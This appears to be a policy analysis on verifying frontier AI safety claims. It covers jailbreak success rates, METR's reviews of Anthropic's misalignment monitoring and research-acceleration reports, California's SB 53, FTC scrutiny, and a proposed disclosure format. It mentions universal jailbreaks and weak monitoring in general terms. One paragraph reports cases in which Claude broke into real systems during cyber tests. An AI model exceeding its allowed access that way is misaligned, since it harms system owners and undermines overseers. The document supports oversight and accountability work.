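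A test can also look larger than it is when the attacks are not independent. If 300 attacks are slight rewordings of one bad idea, they may all fail for the same reason, and the tester learns little more than from a single attempt. The 1% limit then applies only to that idea.

The average success rate matters even less once an attacker finds a working universal jailbreak, because the attacker can reuse or share it and later attempts may succeed almost every time. A useful report should therefore include both the success rate for a fixed set of attacks, which lets readers compare versions, and how long skilled testers needed to find a new attack when they could adapt freely. The second result is closer to what a determined attacker would face, but it depends on the testers' skill and is not a guarantee.

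### What METR saw that the public did not

METR's October 2026 review is a useful example of outside scrutiny with access to withheld material. It covered misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), not misuse, so it does not show whether Anthropic's biology or cyber classifiers work.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked that claim for METR using the company's internal report, which is fuller than the published version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models' abilities were limited and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would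 detect the risk if it were higher.

The internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version could have agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and still had too much confidence in the monitoring, one of the measures supporting it.

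The reviewers had seen only a report, and they called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed none. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced closer scrutiny by a METR team with access similar to an employee's. The company explained that some safety information could help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets, so evaluators would examine it and publish their conclusions.

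In November METR published two more pieces of work on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but "about two" would have been more informative.

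In both cases, the overall conclusion still held in light of the withheld evidence, but the reasons for it looked weaker. Two examples from one company do not establish a general pattern, but they are reason for caution about a summary whose evidence only the developer has seen.

Deeper access did not let the public see more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. But METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell how much they are taking on trust.

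Critics question whether METR is independent enough for that trust. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that some METR staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, as METR itself disclosed, and that METR shares a building with some of those companies' employees. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a substitute for a regulator, which could demand documents and impose penalties.

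Even so, preparing for outside review has already revealed a problem. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. While gathering records for METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million records, which found no others of similar severity. Anthropic might have taken longer to notice the missing records if it had not been preparing them for METR.

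No one seems to have published a review of Anthropic's safeguards against misuse based on comparable access. In October the company named SecureBio, a biosecurity group, as one of its evaluators, and such a group would be well placed to review the biology safeguards.

### State law and the Federal Trade Commission

California has made some of this disclosure compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publicly summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

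The act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. A developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

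The law helps with checking promises, since a company that publishes a rule and breaks it can face a penalty. It does much less to make the rules demanding, because developers write their own frameworks and a vague one is easier to follow than a precise one. The law also does not require developers to let CAISI test a model or to reach any particular result.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can examine whether a company's safety claims were deceptive. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and the company said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

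Long-standing FTC policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about its product when it makes the claim. If a developer advertises that a safeguard stops 99% of attacks, the FTC can ask for the number of attempts and the internal results. The FTC's authority goes further than METR's access because a company cannot simply withdraw from a federal inquiry.

The public may learn little from an FTC case unless it ends in a complaint or a settlement. The FTC is better suited to catching false statements than to judging whether a safeguard is good enough. A deception case might fail against a developer that honestly described a weak classifier. Heavy penalties could lead companies to publish fewer figures, so regulators should treat an honest error in a detailed report more leniently than a deliberately misleading summary.

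### What a checkable agreement would publish

The government and a developer could make an agreement much easier to check without publishing a single dangerous prompt.

| What to publish | What it would let outsiders check | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement's main terms | Whether either side broke them | Security arrangements and account details |
| Dates of access and release, with the model's version | Whether testers had enough time and the right model | Unannounced products |
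| Areas tested, expert hours and level of access | How thorough the test was | Test questions and classified methods |
| Serious weaknesses found, fixed and retested | Whether the developer acted on the results | How each attack works |
| Attempts, successes and false positives, with a description of the sample | Whether the data support the claim | Individual prompts and users' conversations |
| The reasons for redactions and whether they affect the conclusion | How much readers have to take on trust | The redacted material |

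Such a notice could be as short as this invented example: "CAISI received version 3 with reduced safeguards 24 days before release. Six specialists spent 400 hours on cyber and biology tests. They found two universal jailbreaks. The developer fixed both, and CAISI confirmed one of the fixes before release." Attackers would learn almost nothing useful from it, but a journalist would know to ask about the fix that CAISI had not confirmed. If a weakness had not been fixed, CAISI could delay that part of the notice for a set period, such as 90 days.

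The review under Executive Order 14409 needs a further check because the NSA director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The paper also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a power company, for example, could tell why it had been refused that status.

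Such an assessor would add time and cost, and its defence funding would make it less independent of the government than of the developers. But it could read classified results and publish a short statement on whether the tests supported the decision, which would give outsiders a second opinion on evidence they are not allowed to see.
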